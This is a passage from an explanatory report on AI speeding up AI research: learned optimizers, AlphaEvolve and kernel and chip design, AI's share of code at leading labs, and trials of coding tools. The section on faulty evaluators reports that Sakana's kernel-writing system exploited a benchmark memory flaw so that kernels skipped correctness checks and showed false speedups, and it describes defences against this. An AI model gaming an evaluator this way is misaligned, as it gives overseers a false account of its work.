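Here *g* is the current gradient, *m* is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate, and λ controls how strongly the weight is pulled toward zero. Lion blends the average with the current gradient and keeps only the sign of the result. If the average is 0.05 and the gradient is −0.2, the blend is 0.025, so the weight goes down by η, apart from the pull toward zero. If the gradient is −0.6, the blend is −0.015 and the weight goes up by the same amount. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for every weight instead of two. One image model needed at least 16 chips with AdamW but only 8 with Lion.

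The search took about 3,000 days of computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It scored programs on small models that trained in under 20 minutes, but many programs that did well on these models did worse on larger ones, so the researchers retested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger. They also simplified the winner by hand, deleting several unnecessary operations, noticing that three of its lines together just calculated a sign, and merging its two stored averages into one.

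Lion raised the accuracy of image models on ImageNet by up to 2 points and cut the compute for some image training by up to five times. Google also deployed it in the model that predicts clicks on search ads. The results for language models were weaker. Lion helped on two smaller text collections, but on a dataset of 1.6 trillion words and word pieces it made no difference to perplexity in models of up to 7.5 billion weights. The models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on average on language tasks, but Chen and colleagues considered perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that methods discovered on small tasks need especially careful checking at larger scales.

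### VeLO and Muon

VeLO, also from Google, replaces the formula with a neural network that takes in the gradients and outputs the changes to the weights. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained it on a huge variety of small learning problems, using about 4,000 TPU-months. That is roughly 40 times the chip-days of the search for Lion, though the chips may have differed. VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half. On over 85% of the tasks, a single run with VeLO beat the best of 1,000 trials of a conventional optimizer.

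VeLO lost its advantage on bigger jobs, falling behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs approaching 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned conventional method. It also needs the total number of training steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out, and copes poorly if developers later decide to train for longer. These limits rule it out for the large training runs where a faster optimizer would save the most.

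Muon, by contrast, is a human-designed method that Keller Jordan and several collaborators published in late 2024. It adjusts the update to each weight matrix in the middle of the network so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Other developers of large models adopted Muon too, and it spread further among them than Lion or VeLO did.

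So thousands of chip-days of search still left improvements for people to find. This doesn't show that people are better at designing optimizers, because nobody gave people and automated search the same budget and goal. People have also published many optimizers that hardly anyone uses, and Muon is a rare success among them. The search for Lion was also at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space lacked the functions needed to build advanced methods such as Shampoo, an earlier human-designed optimizer closely related to Muon.

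## How has AI improved the code and chips that AI runs on?

Faster code for the same calculation carries much less risk than a new optimizer. A new optimizer changes what a model learns, so developers have to test it at full scale before they can trust it. If faster code produces the same numbers, the model comes out practically the same and the training run ends sooner. A computer can check the output and running time automatically, often within minutes, so this work suits automated search better than most AI research.

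### Kernels

Most of this code consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Training runs the same kernels over and over, so a small saving in one of them adds up.

Kernels often spend much of their time moving numbers rather than calculating. A chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one, so a kernel cuts each matrix into tiles that fit in the fast memory. A kernel that multiplies two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, using square tiles 64 numbers wide, has to load every number 64 times. With tiles 128 wide, it loads every number only 32 times, but each tile takes up four times as much fast memory and may not fit. The best size depends on the matrices, the chip and whatever else is using the memory. Engineers can write rules for choosing the size, which takes months of expert work, or have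 a program try many sizes, which it must do again for every new matrix shape.

Chip design has some of the same advantages. Software can estimate the size, speed and power use of a proposed circuit and check that it still computes the same function. But good estimates take longer, and nobody can patch a circuit after it is made.

### AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and FunSearch

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications with the method taught in school and 49 with a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaTensor treated the problem as a game, learned to play it by reinforcement learning, and found a method that takes 47, but only for a kind of arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. According to *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), DeepMind later conceded that the system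 was a dead end because it could not be extended to other problems.

AlphaDev (2023) treated writing code as a game in which each move added one basic chip instruction. It found sorting routines up to 70% faster on very short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. Engineers added the routines to a widely used C++ library.

FunSearch, also from 2023, used a language model to write candidate programs. It evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the model. Its results included new mathematical constructions and better rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible.

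### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more powerful successor to FunSearch. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines across a whole file and spend hours testing one version on AI chips.

An engineer first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and returns a score. The first version can be crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

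1. It draws one program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes a change, usually as a find-and-replace edit. In 2025 the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied a large volume of ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program. It can start with quick tests, so that faulty versions fail before they use much compute.
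4. The new program goes into the database with its score, and promising programs become the starting points for later rounds.

The database deliberately keeps a variety of programs, because a search that kept only the current leader could get stuck refining one idea.

A language model can make changes that a programmer would consider sensible, unlike the random ones made by the evolutionary searches behind AmoebaNet and *AutoML-Zero*. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for matrix multiplication methods by gradient descent. Over 15 successive changes, it replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, added random noise and introduced a penalty that pushed the numbers toward whole and half values. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method.

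Novikov and colleagues also tested a version without evolution, in which the model worked from the same initial program every time. The full loop did better than this version on both mathematical tasks they tried. This is a more favorable result than most architecture searches achieved against random search, but it comes from two tasks with three runs each.

The choice of language model matters more on hard problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) beat a published record on an easy problem for a few dollars by running AlphaEvolve many times with a cheap model. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. The researchers also report that AlphaEvolve sometimes performs poorly when the score doesn't improve smoothly, because small changes then don't show which direction to search.

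### What it saved at Google

The 48-multiplication method attracted most of the publicity, but Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that it has much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so on ordinary matrices the method could need from 50 to 144 ordinary multiplications. Google's savings came from other changes.

One was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine that has run out of processor capacity can't take another job, even if most of its memory is free, so that memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved the existing rule into a short formula that scores each machine that could take a job:

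$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the same share for memory. If a job would take half of each on machine A, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On machine B, the same job would take 80% of the free processor capacity but only 10% of the free memory, for a score of about −9. The scheduler picks A, because the job would leave B with 90% of its free memory but only 20% of its free processor capacity to use with it.

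The team developed the formula in a simulator using past data and tested it on more recent workloads. After Google introduced it across its data centers, the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of all the company's computing resources, including those not used for AI.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The evaluator timed each version on real chips. The search used half of the matrix shapes, and the team kept the other half to test whether the rule worked more generally. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

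We can also use these two figures to estimate the kernel's share of training time. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of total training time, the kernel must have originally taken up about 5% of it, so even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%.

On a third task, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for the transformer's attention calculation, by 32% in one model that Google runs for users. It did this by editing code that a compiler had generated and optimized, which engineers rarely do.

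Davis found these gains impressive but wrote that Google had published too little for him to assess them. He also asked how much human time and computing the results had taken, and how many attempts had failed. Without those figures, it is hard to know how often an engineer with a slow kernel can expect similar gains.

### What is a 1% saving worth?

A 90-day training run would end about 22 hours sooner. A developer could instead keep the run at 90 days and train about 1% more, or save \$1 million on a \$100 million run.

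Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a 1% saving in compute equals about three and a half days of ordinary progress. Halving the compute would take 69 separate savings of 1%, so matching the usual rate with these alone would require about two a week.

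The saving recurs in every run that uses the kernel, until a new chip or model design makes the rule obsolete. The search also freed up engineers. Novikov and colleagues say it replaced several months of work with days of automated experiments, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the figure as weeks, not months. Kernel specialists are scarce, so the engineering time saved may be worth more than the 22 hours.

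In this case Gemini helped speed up the training of Gemini, a small instance of AI improving AI. Such gains would lead to runaway progress only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Finishing a training run a day early does little to make the next one easier to find, because the resulting model is no better at writing kernels.

### When the evaluator is wrong

Automated search optimizes for the evaluator's measurements, even when they are wrong. Suppose one program in a thousand triggers a bug in the evaluator that makes it look 50 times faster, while the best real speedup is 1.3 times. The search will keep the program that triggers the bug and build on it, even if no model intends to deceive.

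In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes kernels for Nvidia chips. Sakana advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times over common operations in PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. Outside users soon tried the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks and a memory flaw in the evaluator that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

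With a memory flaw of this kind, the evaluator can run the original code and leave the correct answer in the chip's memory after the program has finished with it. If the new kernel is then allocated the same memory for its own answer, it can do nothing, and the evaluator will still find the correct answer there and record an extremely short running time.

Very large speedups should have raised suspicion, because a kernel has to read its inputs and can't run faster than the chip's memory can supply them. An evaluator can reject any result that exceeds this limit. It can also clear the memory and use fresh inputs for each test.

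For scheduling and tiling, Google restricted what AlphaEvolve could change so that a bad proposal could waste time but not give a wrong answer. The scheduling formula only ranked machines that could already run the job, and the tiling rule did not change the kernel's arithmetic. Changes to FlashAttention could have produced wrong answers, so the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

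*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes training DeepSeek models on Huawei's Ascend chips, used another precaution. Its kernel-writing agent could run the accuracy test but not edit it. This prevents the agent from rewriting the test in its own favor, but it would not have prevented the problem at Sakana, where the kernels exploited an existing flaw in the test.

### Kernel-writing agents since AlphaEvolve

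Large companies use several kinds of AI chip, and each kind needs its own kernels. Meta built a system to write them, and *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads, with development time cut from weeks to hours. In one case the system fused a matrix multiplication with the normalization step that follows it, so the intermediate results stayed in fast memory. An expert might well have thought of fusing them, but the system automated the trial and error needed to find tile sizes that worked for every matrix shape in use.

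Other methods can handle some parts of optimization better than an agent. In *SLAI T-Rex*, a separate solver chose the tile sizes before the agent started, which by itself cut matrix multiplication time by 6.55%. The agent could then work on harder changes instead of using its budget on settings that another method could find with fewer resources.

OpenAI has published the clearest comparison of AI with human experts, from its work on Jalapeño, a chip it designed for running finished models. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the experts' code, but that the full model did not speed up by that much. OpenAI also used its coding agent, Codex, to get three models outside the original plan running fast on the chip within two months.

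The engineers had designed Jalapeño with this in mind, making the timing and movement of data predictable so that both people and AI systems could work out how a change would affect speed. The chip's design may therefore explain part of the agents' success, and they may do less well on other chips.

Smaller companies can now use AlphaEvolve too, because it became available to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The payments company Klarna had already used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). That is far more than the 1% saved on Gemini, perhaps because Google's specialists had already removed most of the waste from Gemini's code.

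### AlphaChip

Google started using AI to design chips before language models could help. Its AlphaChip system works on floorplanning, the stage where engineers decide where to put a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory. Poor placement makes the wires longer, which makes the chip slower and increases its power use.

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). A neural network places the components one at a time on a grid. At the end, it receives a reward based on estimated wire length and crowding, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights. The network first trains on other chip blocks, so it doesn't have to learn each new one from scratch. The paper reported that in under six hours the method produced layouts at least as good as those that took human experts months.

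Other chip designers disputed this. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts missing from Google's published code. In their tests, the completed code generally did worse than a commercial tool and than simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer bad ones. They also found that Google's code started from a rough placement by commercial software, which improved its results.

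Igor Markov, a chip design researcher who worked at Synopsys, which sells competing software, went further in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argued that the *Nature* paper left out data needed to check it, used weak baselines, and contained errors serious enough to undermine its conclusions.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other blocks, had used much less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested older kinds of chip. The first objection is serious, since learning from earlier blocks was central to the method. But Google had not released a trained network when the San Diego team ran its tests, so outsiders could not easily have followed the full procedure. *Nature* investigated Google's original paper and let it stand,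 with an addendum in September 2024.

Google also pointed to its own chips. AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, with wires on average 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts, and 25 blocks in the later Trillium, with wires on average 6.2% shorter. This is good evidence that the method is useful to Google, but weaker evidence that it beats the best alternative, because the comparison was with Google's own engineers, on blocks that outsiders can't examine.

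### Language models in chip design

Language models work on an earlier stage of chip design, the code that describes what a circuit does. AlphaEvolve's first contribution to a TPU was to remove some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. The change was tiny, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that standard design software later in the process had independently caught the same waste. By May 2026 Google DeepMind was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. The system also took two days to find better cache replacement rules, which determine what data a chip's fast memory discards. Earlier work of this kind had taken people months.

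In November 2026 OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which gives more detail on Jalapeño and describes a collaboration with the chipmaker AMD. OpenAI had begun using GPT-4o on Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The models' changes shrank the logic in the chip's vector units by about 13% and in its matrix units by about 10%, and tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. With smaller circuits, a chip can fit more of them and do more calculations at once.

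The AMD result is more striking because OpenAI's models improved another company's highly optimized design. The models rewrote the code for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this progress took less than five months and would normally take about a year. The gains were below 10% on blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU.

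The 14% improvement in power, performance and area (PPA) reported in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) is the best result for individual blocks of the chip, although the headline applies it to the whole design. The processor won't necessarily train models 14% faster, since part of the gain may be in area or power, and much of a chip's speed depends on memory and on connections to other chips.

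Improvements to chips also take much longer to reach researchers than improvements to kernels. A team can use a faster kernel in its next training run. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacturing and is keeping others for later versions. Jalapeño went from initial design to the factory in nine months, which OpenAI attributes partly to AI. But the company planned to start using the chip only at the end of 2026, almost two years after GPT-4o began work on its circuits.

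## How did AI come to write most of the code at leading laboratories?

A new chip takes years to reach researchers, but they can start using a better coding tool the day it is released. Writing code is also a much larger part of their work than designing chips.

### From suggestions to finished changes

In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-3 language model on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It named the model Codex and later reused the name for its coding agent. On a test of 164 short programming problems, Codex solved 29% at the first attempt. It solved about 70% when it was allowed 100 attempts at each problem and only one had to pass an automatic check.

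GitHub Copilot, which ran on Codex, suggested code that the programmer could accept with a keystroke or ignore by continuing to type. Copilot could not test its suggestions, so the programmer had to find any mistakes.

Google built a similar tool for its own staff. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) describes a fairly small model with about 500 million weights. Engineers trained it by hiding the rest of a line and having it predict the missing code. A separate program checked each suggestion against fixed rules, such as whether the function it called existed. In the programming language Go, about 8% of suggestions would not have compiled, so they could not have run. The checker caught 80% of these.

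More than 10,000 Google developers were using the tool by July 2022. They accepted at least a quarter of the suggestions they saw, but these supplied only about 3% of the characters in new code. The average accepted one-line suggestion was 21 characters long. Meta's early figures were similar. Its CodeCompose tool made 4.5 million suggestions to 16,000 engineers, who accepted 22% of them, according to DX's *AI-assisted code authoring at scale*. These made up 8% of the code those engineers wrote.

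*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports that AI's share of code characters at Google had reached 50% by June 2024. Chandra and Tabachnyk attribute the increase to larger models, better selection of the surrounding code shown to the model, and training on records of which suggestions engineers had accepted, rejected or corrected. But engineers still decided what to write next, one line or a few lines at a time.

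A coding agent works on a whole task rather than a single line of code. Suppose an engineer tells it that a training script crashes whenever a data file is empty. The model writes a command to search the code for where the script opens files. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model then reads the relevant file, writes a small test that reproduces the crash, and edits the script. When it runs the tests, the crash is gone but another test fails, so it revises the edit. Once all the tests pass, it submits the change with a short explanation, and the engineer decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

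Running the code makes such a difference because small errors add up. A model that gets each line right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of writing 20 correct lines in a row. A Copilot user had to find the bad line, but an agent can often find it by itself if the tests are good enough to expose it.

Agents improved quickly. The SWE-bench benchmark measures whether a model, given a real codebase and bug report, can write a fix that passes the project's tests. Anthropic notes that scores rose in two years from the low single digits to about as high as the test allows. The company released its own agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. By 2026 its engineers were giving agents hours of work at a time, and those agents were passing parts of it to other agents.

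### The published shares

The share of code that AI writes became a popular measure of progress, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast in March 2025 that it would reach 90% within three to six months. Most published figures come from the AI companies themselves.

The share of Google's new code that is written by AI tripled between October 2024 and spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google says that its developers review this code. Anthropic gave its latest figure, 90 percent, in the updated prospectus for its stock market listing, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, gives figures for Microsoft and for programmers in general. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of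 code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gives an outside estimate for Anthropic, based partly on private conversations with the company's employees.

| Date | Where | AI share | What the figure covers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Google | 3% | Characters of new code | Google, in Tabachnyk and Nikolov |
| 2023 | Meta | 8% | Code written by engineers with the completion tool | Meta, in DX |
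| June 2024 | Google | 50% | Characters, leaving out pasted text | Google, in Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| October 2024 | Google | 25% | New code, unit not given | Google, in The Decoder |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged lines | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | About 30% | Code, unit not given | Microsoft's chief executive, in Nolan |
| Fall 2025 | Google | 50% | New code, unit not given | Google, in The Decoder |
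| Fall 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90% | Code across the company, unit not given | A spokesperson, in Nolan |
| January 2026 | US programmers on GitHub | About 29% | Python functions | A study in *Science*, in Nolan |
| Spring 2026 | Google | 75% | New code, unit not given | Google, in The Decoder |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged into production code | Anthropic |
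| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | Code contributions | Anthropic, in Europa Press |

OpenAI is missing from the table because the 100% in the headline of Nolan's article comes from one OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon and was describing only their own code. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, likewise said Claude wrote all of his code, including 49 changes he submitted over two days. He put the share for the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", but the company's spokesperson gave the much lower range in the table.

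### Why honest counts differ

Google's figure for the share of its code written by AI was 50% in June 2024 and 25% that October, but its engineers almost certainly didn't start using less AI. The 50% is the number of characters they accepted from AI divided by the number they accepted plus the number they typed, which leaves out pasted text. If an engineer fills a new file by typing 300 characters, accepting 300 from AI and pasting 400 from elsewhere, AI's share is 50% by this method, though it supplied only 30% of the file. The 25% refers to all new code, which presumably includes pasted text.

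Temporary code makes an even bigger difference. AI researchers write many scripts that they run once, perhaps to plot a result, and never merge. Redwood Research estimated that in fall 2025 AI wrote around half of the lines that Anthropic merged, but closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful. For example, if a team merges 1,000 lines, half of them written by AI, and its agents also write 4,000 lines of temporary scripts, AI has written 4,500 of 5,000 lines, or 90%.

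Anthropic's figures from 2026 show the same gap. Its leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code, including scripts and experimental code, when Claude's share of merged lines was just over 80%. The company considers the lower figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work, and because the lines not credited to Claude include code generated by other software. For example, if Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, other software generated 8 and people typed 10, Claude's share would be 89% after excluding the 8 generated lines.

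Gaps in the records may affect the earliest figure even more. Before Claude Code, Anthropic's staff copied code from a chatbot, and a system that tracks authorship could easily have credited those lines to the engineer. Part of the early increase may therefore have come from better records, but the rise from low single digits to more than 80% is so large that this hardly changes the overall picture.

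Other counts use commits or projects instead of lines. By mid-2026 Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, about 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A commit is a saved set of changes that can contain one line or thousands, so an agent that commits after every small step gets a higher share than one that writes the same code and commits once. Anthropic also found that the share of GitHub projects with any activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. That figure counts a project with a single AI-written fix the same as one that agents wrote entirely.

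The estimate for US programmers has a different weakness, because outside researchers usually see only the finished code and have to estimate who wrote it, while Google can log every suggestion that an engineer accepts. The 29% figure also covers only one programming language. The estimate still suggests that AI writes a much larger share of the code at leading laboratories than it does for other programmers, though the gap may be smaller than the table implies, since AI tools have improved a lot since the researchers collected their data.

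### Code per engineer

AI's share of the code also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If an engineer writes 1,000 lines by hand, AI's share is 80% when AI writes 4,000 lines and 90% when AI writes 9,000. The total doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 lines, but AI's share rises by only 10 percentage points.

Kwa puts merged code per contributor at Anthropic at 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 average in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Europa Press reports that the prospectus gives a figure of more than 45 times the 2024 average for the third quarter.

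That would be more than a fivefold increase in one quarter, after an increase of less than 40% in the quarter before. Better models may explain some of it, but the company may also have changed what it counts. The earlier figures are for merged lines per contributor, meaning anyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months. The prospectus refers to code contributed per engineer. If salespeople and managers have started using Claude for small programming jobs, they probably lower the average per contributor but may not be included in the average per engineer.

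Taken together, the shares and the volumes imply that the code not credited to Claude has also grown. If the total is 8 times the old level and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times as much as an engineer used to produce in total. If the total is 45 times the old level and Claude's share is 90%, the remainder is 4.5 times as much. Engineers are surely not typing several times more code than they did in 2024, since some of them say they no longer type any. Assuming that the shares and the volumes cover the same code, most of the remainder must be code that other software generated or that Claude wrote without being credited. People's true share of new code at Anthropic could then be far below 10%.

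OpenAI has seen similar growth. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, read a roughly eightfold rise in lines of code per contributor from a chart that the company published in November 2026. Experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. Commits on GitHub have also increased, from about one billion in 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026. Anthropic calculates that this weekly rate would come to about 14 billion in a year.

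### Verbose and low-value code

Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reason is that language models tend to write more lines than people do for the same job. They add long comments, handle errors that can never occur, and write several tests when one would be enough.

The best measurement comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The ten who completed both kinds wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with so few people the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If 1.8 also applied at Anthropic, the eightfold rise in lines would mean about a 4.4-fold rise in working functions.

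Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent growth. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the volume was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models don't seem much more verbose than earlier ones. The later rise from 2.5 to 8 times should therefore be mostly additional functionality. The argument is good, but it assumes that engineers still remove unnecessary code before they merge it. As Kwa acknowledges, they may stop reading the code if agents produce it fast enough, and the code could then become more bloated even if the models don't change.

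A harder problem is code that works but isn't very useful. Engineers used to skip small jobs that would take an afternoon, such as building a neater display for their results. Now that an agent can do one in minutes, they ask for it, and each line counts toward AI's share of the code as much as a line of the main training program. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. But an AI company has other reasons to use its own tools as much as possible, such as testing the product and learning what it can do. Redwood Research points out that this can raise AI's share of the code without raising output much.

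Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But the fixes didn't save Anthropic four years of labor, because the company would never have assigned somebody to the job for that long. Their value is whatever the company gained from having fewer errors, which can't be measured by counting lines of code.

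### Review

Before engineers merge a change, a colleague normally reads it to look for bugs and make sure others can understand it. Code completion had already shifted some effort from writing to reading. Chandra and Tabachnyk observed in 2024 that the author of a piece of code was increasingly becoming its reviewer, and that a suggestion was useful only if reading it took less effort than it saved. Agents have taken this shift much further, and Anthropic now describes human review as a bottleneck.

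Suppose that in 2024 each engineer merged 100 lines of code a day and a colleague could check 200 lines an hour. Reviewing each engineer's work would then have taken half an hour a day. With 8 times as much code, it would take four hours. With 45 times as much, it would take 22 and a half hours, so either most of the new code needs little checking or people have stopped reading it line by line. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees now spend time building tools to see what their agents are doing, because they can't read everything the agents produce.

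How much this matters depends on the quality of the code. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about it, but many thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Even if they are right, 8 times as much code of the same quality would contain about 8 times as many bugs.

Anthropic has therefore automated part of the review as well. A version of Claude checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. When the company tested this reviewer on older changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website. Anthropic's own engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool adds something to human review. But it may do worse on code that Claude wrote, if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the author.

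## Do AI tools make engineers faster when it is tested?

More code, even with automated review, only helps if engineers finish their work sooner. Comparing how long jobs take with and without AI is not a reliable test of this when engineers choose which jobs to use it on. Suppose an engineer gives her agent the easy jobs, which take half an hour either way, and does the two-hour jobs by hand. In her records, jobs done with AI will take a quarter as long, although AI has saved her no time. Comparing engineers who use AI with those who don't has a similar problem, because early adopters may already have been more productive, or may have just started a project that needs a lot of new code.

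In a randomized trial, chance determines which people get the AI tool, or which tasks they may use it on. With enough people or tasks, the groups with and without the tool should be alike on average in everything else.

### Trials of code completion

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a small web server in JavaScript, and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). The server had to pass 12 automatic tests, and faster programmers earned more, from \$20 up to \$160. Among the 35 people in each group who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. That is 56% less time, or 2.3 times the speed, though the 95% confidence interval for the time saved is wide, from 21% to 89%.

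Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, the most repeated productivity figure in the reviewed literature comes from this one short exercise.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied ordinary work instead. Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer had each offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers in 2022 or 2023, before giving it to everyone. The combined sample had 4,867 developers. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging.

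Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore had to scale up the difference between the groups to estimate the tool's effect on its users. If 40% of a group starts using a tool and the whole group's output rises by 10%, the tool raised its users' output by about 25%, assuming the invitation had no effect on the others. Scaling also magnifies random error, which is why the results are so imprecise even with thousands of people.

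Across three companies, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The estimates for the individual companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was clearly above zero. A large layoff disrupted another trial at Accenture, and including that trial's very noisy result would lower the combined figure to 21%.

Cui and colleagues also analyzed the same data without relying on the random assignment, by comparing developers' output before and after they adopted Copilot. The estimated gains were 8% at Microsoft, 53% at Accenture and 2% at the manufacturer. Some of the disagreement with the randomized results is noise, but it suggests that letting developers choose whether to adopt the tool can bias estimates in either direction, so lowering every non-randomized estimate would not correct for it.

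In a summer 2024 trial of Google's internal AI tools, Paradis, Grey and colleagues asked 96 of the company's engineers to each add a message-logging service to ten files they had never seen (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Half could use code completion and two other AI features. This group took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the rest. After adjusting for seniority and other differences, the researchers estimated that the tools cut the time by 21%, but the confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more.

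### METR's trial with experienced developers

These results made a slowdown look unlikely. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, then tested 16 experienced programmers on open-source projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and that the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

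Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task, though they didn't have to use it when it was allowed. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one task into several. They completed 246 tasks. When they used AI, it was mostly Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

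Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the analysis adjusted for this.

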